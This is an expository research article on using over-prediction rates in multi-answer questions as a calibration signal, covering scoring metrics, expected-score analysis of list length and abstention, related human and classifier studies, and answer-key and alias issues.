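# Over-prediction rates as a calibration signal for questions with several correct answers

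## Questions with several correct answers, and what over-prediction is

Many questions have more than one correct answer, and some ask for all of them. To answer these, a language model has to select which answers to give and how many. It over-predicts when it gives more answers than there are correct ones. The over-prediction rate is the share of test questions on which a model does this.

The idea of using this rate as a sign of calibration (roughly, whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right) comes from *CrystalXRD-Bench*, a crystallography benchmark from May 2026. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models to name every set of crystal planes behind the tallest peak in an X-ray diffraction pattern. They interpreted a high over-prediction rate as a model compensating for uncertainty by listing extra candidates "rather than abstaining", and suggested that the rate could track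 calibration "without conflating it with raw accuracy".

### Tasks whose answer is a set

The familiar case is the exam question that tells candidates to select all that apply. *SATA-BENCH* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) collects 1,604 of these from reading comprehension, news, law, biomedicine and other fields. One sample prompt gives a news item about Bangladesh and a tender for soft wheat, and lists six possible topics. The correct ones are wheat and grain, and the other four are barley, retail, money supply and sugar. Models were told that at least two options were correct but not exactly how many, which seems to account for much of the difficulty. In a side experiment, three models selected exactly the right options on an average of 33% of questions without the number and 54% with it.

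Unlike questions with printed options, search questions set no limit on the length of the answer list. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) contains 900 prompts for agents, meaning models that browse the web over many steps. Many of the prompts require every item that meets some conditions, such as all countries with between 1 and 2 million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 and a measles immunization rate of at least 85%. The agent has to decide when to stop without any confirmation that its list is complete. Another matching country may not exist, or it may be on a page that the agent has not opened.

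Extraction from documents is a milder version, because everything that belongs in the answer is in the text. In *Padding to k*, Barali and Paudel (2026) tested models on 558 real documents, each containing zero to six items of the requested kind, such as medications in a case report. In their opening example, an email contains one request, and the prompt shows an output format with a minimum of three entries. Qwen3.5-9B returned three: the request, a sentence that asks for nothing, and the sign-off "Thanks, Alan".

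A differential diagnosis is a list of plausible explanations for a patient's condition. In *Evaluating Multiple LLM Generations with Validated Task Coverage* (2026), a model names at most seven diagnoses for each of 302 published hospital cases, and the score compares them with a human-written list. *EarlyDx* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses the records of 154,834 emergency visits. Its models write diagnoses as free text from what the record contained at admission, and the answer key consists of the diagnoses that the hospital recorded for the visit. An extra entry means different things in these two tasks. A differential is meant to keep options open, so a cautious extra candidate is not obviously a fault there, even though it lowers precision whenever the human's list omits it.

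### Scoring a list

All of these tasks involve comparing two sets. The answer key is the set of all correct answers to a question. The list is the set of distinct answers the model gives, so a repeated answer counts once. For example, the key for the question "Which planets in the Solar System have no moons?" has two members, Mercury and Venus. If a model lists Mercury, Venus, Earth and Mars, the usual scores are as follows.

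- Precision is the share of listed answers that are correct. Two of the four are, so precision is 0.5.
- Recall is the share of correct answers that the model listed. It listed both, so recall is 1.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, $2PR/(P+R)$. Here that is $2 \times 0.5 \times 1 / 1.5$, or about 0.67.
- The Jaccard score divides the number of correct answers listed by the number of answers that are in the list, the key or both. That is 2 divided by 4, or 0.5.
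- Exact match is 1 if the list equals the key and 0 otherwise. Here it is 0.

Xu and colleagues rank the models in their diffraction benchmark by Jaccard, while Gupta and colleagues rank their search agents by F1. Jaccard equals $F_1/(2-F_1)$, so the two scores always rank two answer lists for a single question in the same order, but averages over many questions can produce different rankings. A test score is usually the mean of the scores on the separate questions. Li and colleagues also pool the counts from all visits before dividing, which gives visits with long lists more influence on precision.

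### Over-prediction and spurious answers

A model over-predicts on a question when its list of answers is longer than the key and under-predicts when its list is shorter, regardless of which answers the list contains. A spurious answer is a listed answer that is not in the key. The planet question shows how over-predicting differs from listing spurious answers.

| List (key: Mercury, Venus) | Precision | Recall | F1 | Jaccard | Exact match | Spurious answers | Length |
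|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury, Venus | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | equal to key |
| Mercury, Venus, Earth, Mars | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | over-prediction |
| Mercury | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | under-prediction |
| Mercury, Earth, Mars | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0 | 2 | over-prediction |
| Earth, Mars | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | equal to key |
| Earth, Mars, Jupiter | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | over-prediction |

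Both answers in the list "Earth, Mars" are wrong, but the model has not over-predicted, because it gave two answers to a question that has two. Similarly, if the answer key is {a, b}, the list {c, d} scores zero on every metric but does not count towards the over-prediction rate.

The implication does hold in the other direction. A list of distinct answers that is longer than the key cannot fit inside it, so over-prediction always brings at least one spurious answer. The exact relation takes one line of arithmetic. The length of the list is the number of correct answers listed plus the number of spurious ones, and the length of the key is the number of correct answers listed plus the number missed. Subtracting the second from the first gives

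$$\text{length of list} - \text{length of key} = \text{spurious answers} - \text{missed answers}.$$

A model therefore over-predicts exactly when its wrong answers outnumber the correct answers it missed. If it gives one wrong answer for each correct answer it misses, it can be wrong on every question and still have an over-prediction rate of zero.

People and models often give lists of the right length with the wrong contents. The non-expert human annotators in *SATA-BENCH* chose the right number of options on 34% of questions but the right set on only 18%, so nearly half of their right-length selections included a wrong option. Claude 3 Sonnet, the model that most often chose the right number, did so on 48% of questions and chose the right set on 36%. In the diffraction benchmark, the two least accurate models gave lists about as long as the most accurate model's.

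The second and third rows of the table show why it helps to look at length separately. One list has two planets too many and the other has one too few, yet both have the same F1, Jaccard score and exact match. Their precision and recall differ, but anyone who reads only a headline accuracy score can't tell the two lists apart.

Other papers define their categories slightly differently. Gupta and colleagues call a response hedging if it includes every correct answer plus at least one wrong one, as the list of four planets does. "Mercury, Earth, Mars" is also an over-prediction, but they would class it as partially correct, and "Earth, Mars, Jupiter" as fully incorrect, so their category covers only over-predictions with perfect recall. Barali and Paudel's "over-count" is much closer to over-prediction. They remove repeats and placeholders such as "N/A" from the output, then check whether more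 entries remain than there are true items. They separately count entries that match no true item, as extra entries.

### Abstention and calibration

The proposal contrasts inflating a list with abstaining, so it needs a clear definition of abstention. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the subject, defines abstention as "the refusal to answer a query", but also describes a spectrum of behaviour that includes expressions of uncertainty and conflicting conclusions. Under that broader definition, a long list of rival candidates might count as abstention, and the contrast would disappear. The proposal only makes sense under the strict definition, where a model abstains when it returns an empty list or explicitly declines to answer.

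*AbstentionBench* (2025), a benchmark of questions that a model should decline, makes a similar distinction in its instructions to the grading model. A response that answers the question as written, without enough caveats or signs of uncertainty, is not an abstention, so listing four planets with no comment counts as an answer. In an intermediate case, the model lists the items it has found and notes that there are fewer than requested. Barali and Paudel treat this as a form of abstention.

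Calibration also has a strict sense. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a classifier perfectly calibrated if, for every level of confidence $p$, a share $p$ of the predictions it makes with that confidence are correct:

$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p,$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the prediction, $Y$ the true label and $\hat{P}$ the stated confidence. Of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be right. This is a property of many predictions taken together, and it is separate from accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, give the example of a model that is always 70% confident and is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, though nobody can tell in advance which of its answers are the right ones. The two properties also come apart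 in real models: *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared 15 models on 200 questions, and the most accurate one was not the best calibrated.

To measure calibration, an evaluator needs a confidence and a judgment of correctness for each prediction. A list of answers without probabilities can be judged for correctness, but it includes no confidences. The list "Mercury, Venus, Earth, Mars" could come from a model that gives each planet a 95% chance of being correct and is wrong about two of them. It could also come from a model that gives Mercury and Venus 95% and the other two 20%, and includes those two just in case. The first model is overconfident and the second may be well calibrated, but their lists are identical. Anyone who uses list length as a calibration signal therefore needs an argument that connects length with doubt.

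Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense's account of confidence allows for such an argument. Besides the probabilities a model assigns to its output and the confidence it states in words, they recognize behavioural signals of confidence, such as hedging and refusing to answer. Adding extra candidate answers to a list could be a form of hedging. They also warn that the different signals are not interchangeable, and that a model can be well calibrated on one and poorly calibrated on another.

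In conformal prediction, the size of a set of answers already serves as a measure of uncertainty. This statistical method scores candidate answers on held-out questions with known answers, then uses those scores and a chosen error rate $\alpha$ to set a threshold. For a new question, the set includes every candidate that passes the threshold. If the new questions are of the same kind as the held-out ones, the set contains at least one acceptable answer with probability at least $1-\alpha$, the guarantee used in *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026). *Conformal Sets in Multiple-Choice Question Answering under Black-Box Settings* (2025) reports that better models reach the same coverage with smaller sets, and takes this as support for measuring uncertainty by set size. The comparison is fair because the method holds all the models to one level of coverage. Without that constraint, a model that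 can write any number of answers may produce longer lists than another model because it is less sure, or because it has a lower bar for including answers.

Questions with several correct answers also make more established measures of uncertainty less reliable. One common method asks a model the same question many times and uses agreement among the responses as a measure of confidence. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two questions on which 18 of 20 responses are correct. One asks for the active ingredient in Tylenol. All 18 correct responses agree, so the estimated confidence is 0.9. The other asks for an over-the-counter headache drug. Six responses name acetaminophen and twelve name ibuprofen, so the estimated confidence for acetaminophen is 0.3, even though both answers are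 correct.

The same thing happened across their benchmark, in which a model needs to name only one correct answer. As the number of correct answers per question rose from one to six, the accuracy of LLaMA-3.1-70B rose from 48.0% to 61.7%, while its agreement-based confidence fell from 51.3% to 35.9%. Much of the variety that looked like doubt came from the model knowing more than one correct answer. The length of a list would be misleading in the same way, since a model may give a long list because the question has many correct answers. Measuring over-prediction avoids this problem by comparing the list with the answer key, but the comparison does not explain why a model added the surplus answers.

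## Why a longer list can take the place of abstaining

A model might add surplus answers simply because the scoring rule rewards longer lists. When a model gives two answers similar probability, listing both often yields a higher expected F1 than picking one. An empty list scores zero under all the usual rules, so abstaining forfeits any credit a guess might have earned.

### Expected scores for lists of different lengths

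Suppose a question has exactly one correct answer and a model considers four candidates, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The best list of any given length contains the most likely candidates, so the model only has to compare five lists: the empty list and the top one, two, three or four candidates. A list's expected F1 is the probability that it contains the correct answer, times its F1 if it does. For example, the top two candidates include the correct answer with probability 0.7. If they do, the precision is 0.5 and the recall is 1, so the F1 is 0.67 and the expected F1 is 0.7 × 0.67, or 0.47.

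| Expected score | Empty list | One answer | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| F1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Jaccard | 0 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Penalized Jaccard | 0 | 0.40 | 0.175 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Exact match | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Penalized Jaccard is the ordinary Jaccard score, multiplied by the key's length divided by the list's length when the list is longer than the key. If the key has one answer and a list of $k$ answers includes it, the Jaccard score is $1/k$ and the penalty multiplies it by another $1/k$, so the penalized score is $1/k^2$.

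Any list with more than one answer is an over-prediction here. A model that maximizes expected F1 lists two answers and over-predicts, while a model that assigns the same probabilities but maximizes expected Jaccard or exact match lists one and doesn't. On a test of such questions, the first model's over-prediction rate would be 100% and the second's would be 0%.

No list does worse than the empty one in any row. The empty list earns nothing, while a single answer with any chance of being correct, however small, earns something on average under every score. Abstaining is therefore never the best choice under these scores when a question has an answer.

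The F1 row follows a simple rule. A list of $k$ answers that contains the correct one has an F1 of $2/(k+1)$, so two answers beat one when

$$\tfrac{2}{3}(p_1 + p_2) > p_1, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p_2 > \tfrac{1}{2}p_1.$$

The model should add its second choice whenever it is more than half as likely as its first. In the example, 0.3 is more than half of 0.4. For longer lists, let $P_k$ be the total probability of the $k$ answers already listed. Adding one more raises the expected F1 when

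$$p_{k+1} > \frac{P_k}{k+1},$$

and the right-hand side is exactly half the expected F1 of the current list. After two answers it is 0.7/3, or about 0.23, and the third candidate, at 0.2, just misses it.

Jaccard behaves differently because its expected value, $P_k/k$, is the average probability of the listed answers, so adding a less likely candidate lowers it. If all four candidates had a probability of 0.25, listing one answer would have the same expected score as listing all four, though penalized Jaccard would still favor listing one.

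### Charging for wrong answers

Abstaining becomes worthwhile only if wrong answers cost something. Suppose a model gains 1 point for each correct answer and loses $c$ points for each spurious one. An answer with probability $p$ then adds $p - c(1-p)$ to the expected score, which is positive when

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

With $c = 1$, the model should include only answers that are more likely right than wrong, and none of the four candidates is. Listing the best one has an expected score of −0.2 and listing all four has −2, so the model should return an empty list, which scores 0. With $c = 1/3$, the threshold falls to 0.25, and the best list has two answers and an expected score of 0.27. With no deduction, the model should list all four. The evaluator's choice of $c$ therefore determines whether the same model should abstain, list two answers or list every candidate.

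This rule judges each answer separately, so it works the same way however many correct answers there are. Deductions have drawbacks, at least for people. In *Addressing the Shortcomings of Traditional Multiple-Choice Tests*, Otoyo and Bush note that deductions have caused concern in exams that let candidates choose several options. Their study used a scheme without deductions that let candidates split one bet on an answer into two half-bets.

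### More than one correct answer

Choosing Jaccard prevents padding only when there is a single correct answer. Suppose a model is certain that answer a is correct and thinks there is a 55% chance that b is also correct, so the key is either {a} or {a, b}. If it lists only a, its expected Jaccard score is 0.45 × 1 + 0.55 × 0.5, or 0.725. If it lists both, its expected score is 0.55 × 1 + 0.45 × 0.5, or 0.775, even though the longer list has a 45% chance of being an over-prediction. The model should add b whenever its probability is above 50%. The length penalty raises this threshold to 60%, so under penalized Jaccard the model should leave b out.

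Jaccard can also favour including answers that are probably wrong, which seems less reasonable than including answers that are probably right. Suppose exactly two of five options are correct and a model assigns equal probability to every pair, so each option has a 40% chance of being correct. The expected Jaccard scores for lists of one to five options are 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.38 and 0.40. The best choice is therefore to select everything, even though three of the five selections are certain to be wrong. With the length penalty, the scores become 0.20, 0.30, 0.23, 0.19 and 0.16, and the best list has two options, the same number as the answer key.

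The penalty works well in this example because the model has access to the length of the key. It doesn't encourage abstention, since an empty list still scores zero. A model with no information about which two options are correct should pick two at random, and its over-prediction rate will then be zero.

### The F1 threshold

Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved a more general version of the F1 rule in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*. If a classifier gives every possible label a calibrated probability, it maximizes F1 by predicting every label whose probability is at least half of the best F1 it can achieve.

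To see why, write F1 for a whole batch of predictions as

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{correct answers listed}}{\text{total length of lists} + \text{total length of keys}}.$$

Adding an answer with probability $s$ increases the numerator by $2s$ on average and the denominator by 1. This raises the ratio when $s$ is greater than half the current F1. The theorem also covers classifiers whose scores are not probabilities. Such a classifier should predict a label when the odds that the label is correct, given its score, are at least the Jaccard score of the best classifier.

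The threshold is half the highest F1 the classifier can reach. Since F1 can't exceed 1, the threshold is never above 0.5, and it falls as the classifier gets worse. A classifier that can reach an F1 of 0.9 should leave out anything with a probability below 0.45, while one that can only reach 0.3 should include everything above 0.15. Lipton and colleagues show that a classifier with no information, which gives every item the same probability, should predict the label for every item, however rare the label is.

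Questions with one correct answer show the same pattern. A model that gives the four candidates probabilities of 0.9, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02 maximizes its expected F1 by listing one. The model in the table should list two. A model that gives each candidate 0.25 should list all four, for an expected F1 of 0.40. All three could be perfectly calibrated but differ in how well they can distinguish the correct answer from the others. A high over-prediction rate could therefore come from a well-calibrated model that is poor at making this distinction and lists as many answers as it needs to maximize its expected F1.

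However, a less able model should not always give a longer list. If a model has narrowed a question down to two equally likely answers, it should list both, for an expected F1 of 0.67. Another model might give one answer a probability of 0.5 and spread the rest evenly over five others. It should list only the most likely answer, because each of the others has a probability of 0.1, which is less than half of 0.5. Its expected F1 is then 0.5. The second model is more uncertain, yet its list should be shorter. The best length depends on whether the uncertainty is concentrated in a few likely alternatives or spread over many unlikely ones.

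The best list for one question can also depend on the other questions on the test. When an evaluator pools all the predictions before computing F1, one threshold applies to the whole batch. Lipton and colleagues give the example of an item with a probability of 0.1, which the classifier should predict if no other item in the batch has a higher probability. In a large batch where everything else has a probability of 0.5, the best F1 is about 2/3, so the classifier should leave out any item below 1/3, including this one. When the evaluator instead averages F1 over separate questions, each question has its own threshold. A model may therefore need to give longer or shorter lists depending on whether the evaluator pools or averages, even if its probabilities stay the same.

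Lipton and colleagues regard some of these consequences as undesirable. In one of their examples, a classifier tags biomedical articles with a vocabulary of 26,853 terms. If it loses the features that would let it recognize rare terms, and the evaluator averages F1 over the terms, its best policy is to predict those rare terms often. Lipton and colleagues also warn that thresholding for F1 makes it hard to relate a system's predictions to its probabilities. This makes it harder to infer calibration from the length of a list, because the length depends on the threshold as well as the probabilities.

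### Guessing on questions with a single answer

A language model can behave as if it computed expected scores even if it doesn't, because developers may choose training data, methods and models based on test results, and habits that raise the scores will tend to survive. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues make this argument about single-answer questions in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026). They attribute the persistence of confident falsehoods partly to tests that give 1 point for a correct answer and nothing for an error or an abstention.

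Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never optimal on a test that gives one point for a correct answer and zero for a wrong answer or an abstention. Every question has some response that would earn the point, so whatever the model believes, at least one response must have a positive chance of being correct. The expected score for that response is therefore above zero, which is more than the model gets for abstaining. Most of the popular tests work this way. Of ten influential evaluations that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, only one gives any credit for expressing uncertainty, and the credit is minimal. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, makes the same complaint about four benchmarks of general knowledge, everyday reasoning, programming and arithmetic, all of which give no credit for declining to answer.

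In an experiment with 4,326 factual questions, Kalai and colleagues showed how scoring by accuracy alone discourages caution. They had Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers were inconsistent. This reduced every model's errors, but also its accuracy. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 0.49 to 0.42, for example, and Grok 4's from 0.49 to 0.36. When they instead deducted a point for each error, the cautious versions scored higher, with GPT-5 rising from 0.05 to 0.28 and Grok 4 from 0.02 to 0.21.

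Their remedy is to penalize errors and state the penalty in the question, which they call an open rubric. With a penalty of $L$ points, a model should answer only if its chance of being right exceeds $L/(1+L)$, the same threshold as for $c$ above. A penalty of 1 requires 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 requires 75% and a penalty of 9 requires 90%. The models abstained more often when the stated threshold was higher, but not often enough. Without the consistency check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering.

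The case against abstaining applies fully to lists, since an empty list also scores zero. But it doesn't explain why a model would give more than one answer. Exact match is a right-or-wrong score of the kind that Kalai and colleagues criticize, and it encourages a model to guess the single most likely set. A score can favour extra candidates only if it gives partial credit to a list that includes wrong answers, as F1 always does and Jaccard does when there are several correct ones. A benchmark that ranks models by exact match therefore gives them a reason not to abstain, but any extra candidates must have another cause, such as habits the models learned on other tasks.

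### Hedging among wrong answers

Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, replied to the first version of this argument, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Burns agrees that tests reward guessing but objects that a penalty for errors depends only on the answer a model gives, not on how the model divides its remaining belief. Burns compares two models that both give the correct answer to a multiple-choice question a probability of 40%. The first puts 59% on wrong options and 1% on "I don't know". The second puts 21% on wrong options and 39% on "I don't know". Both get the same accuracy score, but Burns considers the first, which hedges among wrong answers, more dangerous.

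The proposed replacement, the distributional correctness score, is

$$(p_c - P_W)(1 - p_{\text{idk}}),$$

where $p_c$ is the probability of the correct answer, $P_W$ the total probability of the wrong ones and $p_{\text{idk}}$ the probability of "I don't know". The model that hedges among wrong answers scores (0.40 − 0.59) × 0.99, or −0.19. The one that hedges toward "I don't know" scores (0.40 − 0.21) × 0.61, or +0.12. Full abstention scores zero. Evaluators can also weight the two probabilities in the first bracket differently, which moves the threshold for guessing away from 50%. Burns applied the score to six models on 12 existing benchmarks, and on half of the benchmarks every model scored below zero.

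The over-prediction rate is based on a similar contrast. A padded list is a visible form of hedging among wrong answers, while an empty list or explicit refusal corresponds to "I don't know". Burns gives a reason to care about this difference even when both models are equally likely to be right.

The score doesn't measure calibration, however, and Burns doesn't claim that it does. Suppose a model's actual confidence is 60% in one answer and 40% in another. If it reports those probabilities, its expected score is 0.04. If it reports 100% for the likelier answer, its expected score is 0.20. Exaggerating its confidence raises its expected score once the model is past the threshold. The score also requires a probability for each option, which a written list doesn't supply.

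### A set of answers as partial abstention

The proposals for scoring single answers sort responses into correct, incorrect and abstained. A response that gives the right answer alongside some wrong ones doesn't clearly belong to any of these categories. Ravikumar counts partial answers as a separate category but leaves open how to score them. Long before language models, researchers in pattern recognition treated such responses as a milder form of abstention.

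An ordinary classifier with a reject option either names one class or declines to decide. Ha (1997), in *The optimum class-selective rejection rule*, studied classifiers that can also name several classes. When such a classifier can't reliably choose one class, it assigns the item to the subset of most likely classes and rejects only the others. A companion paper by Ha (1997) counts the decision as correct if the true class is in the subset. Since a classifier could avoid all errors by naming every class, Ha judges it by both its error rate and the average number of classes it names. Full abstention is then equivalent to giving the longest possible list, since *Learning Nondeterministic Classifiers* describes rejection as the special case in which the prediction includes all the classes.

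A single score has to put a value on such a partial answer. Discounted accuracy, one existing proposal, gives a set of $k$ classes a score of $1/k$ if it contains the true class and 0 otherwise. With one correct answer, this is the same as Jaccard. Zaffalon, Corani and Mauá (2012), in *Evaluating credal classifiers by utility-discounted predictive accuracy*, sought a principled way to score set-valued predictions. Their earlier conference paper, *Utility-Based Accuracy Measures to Empirically Evaluate Credal Classifiers* (2011), derives discounted accuracy from a betting game. A classifier that names $k$ classes but must bet on one can pick among them at random. If its set contains the true class, it then wins $1/k$ of the time, whichever class is true. It can't guarantee a higher win rate, so $1/k$ is the set's value to a bettor who cares only about average winnings.

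Zaffalon and colleagues compare a physician who always lists every possible disease with one who always names a single disease at random. Discounted accuracy gives them the same score on average, even though the first admits to not knowing and the second conceals it. Zaffalon and colleagues argue that the difference lies in variability. The complete list earns the same small reward every time, while the random guess usually earns nothing and occasionally earns the full reward, so anyone averse to risk will prefer the list. They therefore pass discounted accuracy through a utility function that rises more slowly as the reward grows, which makes a correct set of two classes worth more than half a point.

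F1 already does this when there is one correct answer. A set of $k$ classes that includes the correct one has a discounted accuracy of $x = 1/k$ and an F1 of $2x/(1+x)$, so a set of two scores 0.67. Penalized Jaccard is $x^2$, which gives the same set 0.25, less than the 0.5 a model would average by picking one of the two at random. Seen this way, the rows of the table differ in how much credit a model gets for honestly answering "one of these two".

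Zaffalon and colleagues tested their approach on problems with two classes, where the only possible hedge is to name both. They valued that hedge at 0.65 and compared a standard classifier with one that hedges when its data don't settle which class is right. On artificial data, the standard classifier had higher discounted accuracy, but the hedging classifier had slightly higher utility. The hedging classifier also had slightly higher utility on a real data set, though lowering the hedge's value to 0.60 would have given the standard classifier a slight advantage there. They also show that the advantage of hedging over random guessing shrinks as the number of decisions grows, because luck averages out, so a patient who will get one diagnosis has more reason to value the hedge than a trader who makes many transactions a day.

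People also use longer answers to deal with doubt. Luna, Higham and Martín-Luengo (2011), in *Regulation of Memory Accuracy With Multiple Answers*, call this the plurality option. In their first experiment, 24 people watched a slideshow of a robbery, did Sudoku for seven minutes and then answered 20 questions about what they had seen. Each question had five options, one of them correct. Participants gave a single answer and a plural answer, which was the single answer plus two other options. They rated their confidence in each from 0 to 100% and chose which of the two they would report as a witness in court. A second experiment repeated this with 20 people, 15 questions and slides of a murder scene. This time participants judged how likely each answer was to be correct, and were reminded that choosing more options makes success more likely.

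| | Robbery experiment | Murder experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to report the three-option answer | 57% | 66% |
| Accuracy of all single answers | 45% | 33% |
| Accuracy of all three-option answers | 78% | 75% |
| Mean confidence or likelihood, single answers | 58% | 59% |
| Mean confidence or likelihood, three-option answers | 68% | 65% |

The higher accuracy of the three-option answers isn't surprising, because choosing three options out of five at random would succeed 60% of the time. It is more telling that, in both experiments, the single answers people reported were more accurate than the ones they passed over for the longer answer, and people were much more confident in the ones they reported. This is good evidence that people give longer answers when they are less sure. A later study by Luna and Martín-Luengo found that being allowed to give a longer answer raised accuracy even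 after participants had received misinformation about the event.

People often made the wrong choice, though. When they reported a wrong single answer, the three-option answer would have been right 27% of the time in the robbery experiment and 38% in the murder experiment. When they reported a correct three-option answer, the single answer would also have been right in 31% and 24% of cases, respectively. They were more confident in the single answers they reported than in the three-option answers they reported, although the three-option answers were right more often. Luna and colleagues suggest that people think of themselves as either knowing or not knowing, which makes them too confident in single answers and not confident enough in longer ones.

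The experiments support the link between length and doubt that matters for the over-prediction rate, but they provide less evidence about abstention. Participants had to report either one option or three, so the experiments can't show whether people would rather lengthen an answer than decline. Luna and colleagues suggest adding an "I don't know" response in future work. The poor match between confidence and accuracy also shows that someone can hedge in roughly the right places and still be badly calibrated.

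In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025) apply partial abstention to language models. They point out that "I don't know" is equivalent to giving the set of all possible answers, and they regard hedged statements as a soft form of abstention. Their method asks a model the same question many times and groups the responses by meaning. It starts with the most common answer and adds similar ones to form larger and larger sets. A language model then rewrites each set as a single, vaguer claim. For example, if the responses to "What is the largest US city?" include Los Angeles, New York and Chicago, the method might combine the first two and answer "a coastal city". The researchers use held-out questions to determine how vague the claims must be to keep the error rate below a chosen limit. By answering less specifically, a model with 7 billion parameters beat the much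 larger GPT-4o on factual accuracy.

In all this work, only one answer is correct and a set means "one of these". A witness who says that the robber wore a beret, a baseball cap or a bandanna is right if it was a beret. When a question asks for every correct answer, the list means "all of these". A model that lists Mercury, Venus, Earth and Mars as the planets without moons has made two false statements, even if it included Earth and Mars only because it was uncertain about them. The list amounts to partial abstention only if the model marks those two as doubtful, and a score that compares the list with the answer key will be the same either way.

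## Preparing the questions, the answer key and the prompt

The over-prediction rate depends on the answer key, the scoring and the prompt as well as the model. If the answer key has gaps, a complete list looks too long, and if a scorer counts two names for one thing as two answers, a list looks longer than it is. In one experiment, the same models over-predicted on 34.5% of lists when the prompt mentioned no number of answers and on 90.1% when software forced them to reach a specified number.

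### Checking the answer key

QAMPARI, a set of questions with several answers each, includes one about manga drawn by Ryoichi Ikegami. The answer key lists six titles, but *From Loops to Oops* (Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues, 2024) points out that it omits *Spider-Man: The Manga*, which Ikegami also drew. A model that lists all seven is fully correct but is scored as over-predicting. A model that finds only four of the seven is unaffected, so gaps in a key inflate the rates of the most thorough models. Wrong answers in a key lower the rates, because they make the key longer and hide real over-predictions.

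Scales, Schärli and Bousquet (2025), in *Evaluation of retrieval-based QA on QUEST-LOFT*, re-judged the benchmark's entire answer key by hand. QUEST-LOFT has 100 questions based on Wikipedia categories, such as "Films about sisters shot in Paris", and draws its answers from 328 Wikipedia pages. When they looked into apparent errors, they found that some answers marked wrong were correct but missing from the key, and that the evidence didn't support some answers in the key.

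For each question, the researchers pooled the original key with the answers from every system they had tested. They checked each candidate against the text the models had seen, the full Wikipedia page and outside sources such as IMDb, then labelled it a match, debatable or not a match. Before scoring, they deleted the debatable answers from both the key and the models' lists, so including one did not affect a model's score. For a question about 1990s American buddy action films that aren't comedies, they deleted *Fled* and kept *Point Break* and *Die Hard with a Vengeance*. Twelve of the 100 questions have no clear match left, so any answer remaining on a model's list for those questions is an over-prediction.

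Scores rose considerably with the revised key. On the share of questions for which a model's list includes every answer in the key, Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 0.28 in the original study to 0.50 when it read the whole collection, and from 0.35 to 0.55 when a search step first picked out relevant passages. Scales and colleagues infer that a third or more of the original errors came from incorrect or debatable keys. That estimate may be too high, because they also merged passages from the same page, which made the task easier. The improvement also can't show how many correct answers the original key lacked, since adding answers to a key can only lower this score.

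Pooling finds a missing answer only if at least one of the tested systems gave it. An evaluator who adds a new model should therefore check that model's surplus answers before counting them as errors.

A key can also be too short because it defines the answers more narrowly than the question does. Qian (2026), in *From Unreliable to Usable*, had models extract hacker groups, software vulnerabilities and attack techniques from reports on cyberattacks. The key includes only the primary ones in each attack. GLM-5.3-Flash listed an average of 15.1 vulnerabilities per report, while the key never had more than two. Qian estimates that 65.6% of the false positives were background mentions, which the report names but which weren't part of the attack. Another 19.9% were relevant to the attack but outside the key, and only 1.2% had no support in the report. These shares are approximate because language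 models labelled the false positives. A high over-prediction rate on this test would partly reflect the mismatch between question and key, which an evaluator could reduce by telling the models what counts as primary.

Since over-prediction depends only on the key's length, an evaluator can check a key by having people count the answers independently. Barali and Paudel each counted the items in 40 of their documents without seeing the key, and agreed with its count on 35 and 38 of them. They had first written rules for ambiguous cases, such as an email that phrases one request twice, and applying these rules changed the original annotators' count for 24% of the documents. The changes hardly affected their main comparison between prompts, because an error in the key affects every prompt in a similar way, but such errors can shift the rate reported for a single prompt.

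### Merging equivalent answers

Before counting the answers in a list, the evaluator has to merge repeats and alternative names. In Qian's data, "Winnti Group" and "APT41" can refer to the same hackers, and a scorer that doesn't match the two names marks one of them wrong. Recognizing such aliases raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's precision on hacker groups from 0.39 to 0.57 in one comparison.

The over-prediction rate is less sensitive to aliases. If the key has "APT41" and the model lists only "Winnti Group", a naive scorer records one spurious answer and one missed answer, but the list is still the right length. The alias inflates the length only if the model gives both names. To compute the rate, an evaluator has to recognize equivalent answers within the list and within the key, but doesn't have to match the list to the key. This is useful because automatic matching can be unreliable. Barali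 and Paudel's program was right 98% of the time when it labelled an entry a true item, but only 69% of the time when it labelled one invented.

Some tasks are designed so that each answer can be written in only one way. Scales and colleagues, for example, had the models answer with document numbers, which a program then converted to titles. Where that isn't possible, the evaluator needs a table of equivalent answers or a rule for generating them, as with equivalent crystal indices in diffraction.

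Exact repeats also need merging. Ivgi and colleagues, who counted only the first appearance of each fact, found that small models often filled a list by repeating facts, while larger models invented new ones.

Near-repeats are harder to catch. Barali and Paudel's program merges entries with almost the same words, but one of the authors found that it had counted an entry as new when the entry only restated an earlier one with three extra words.

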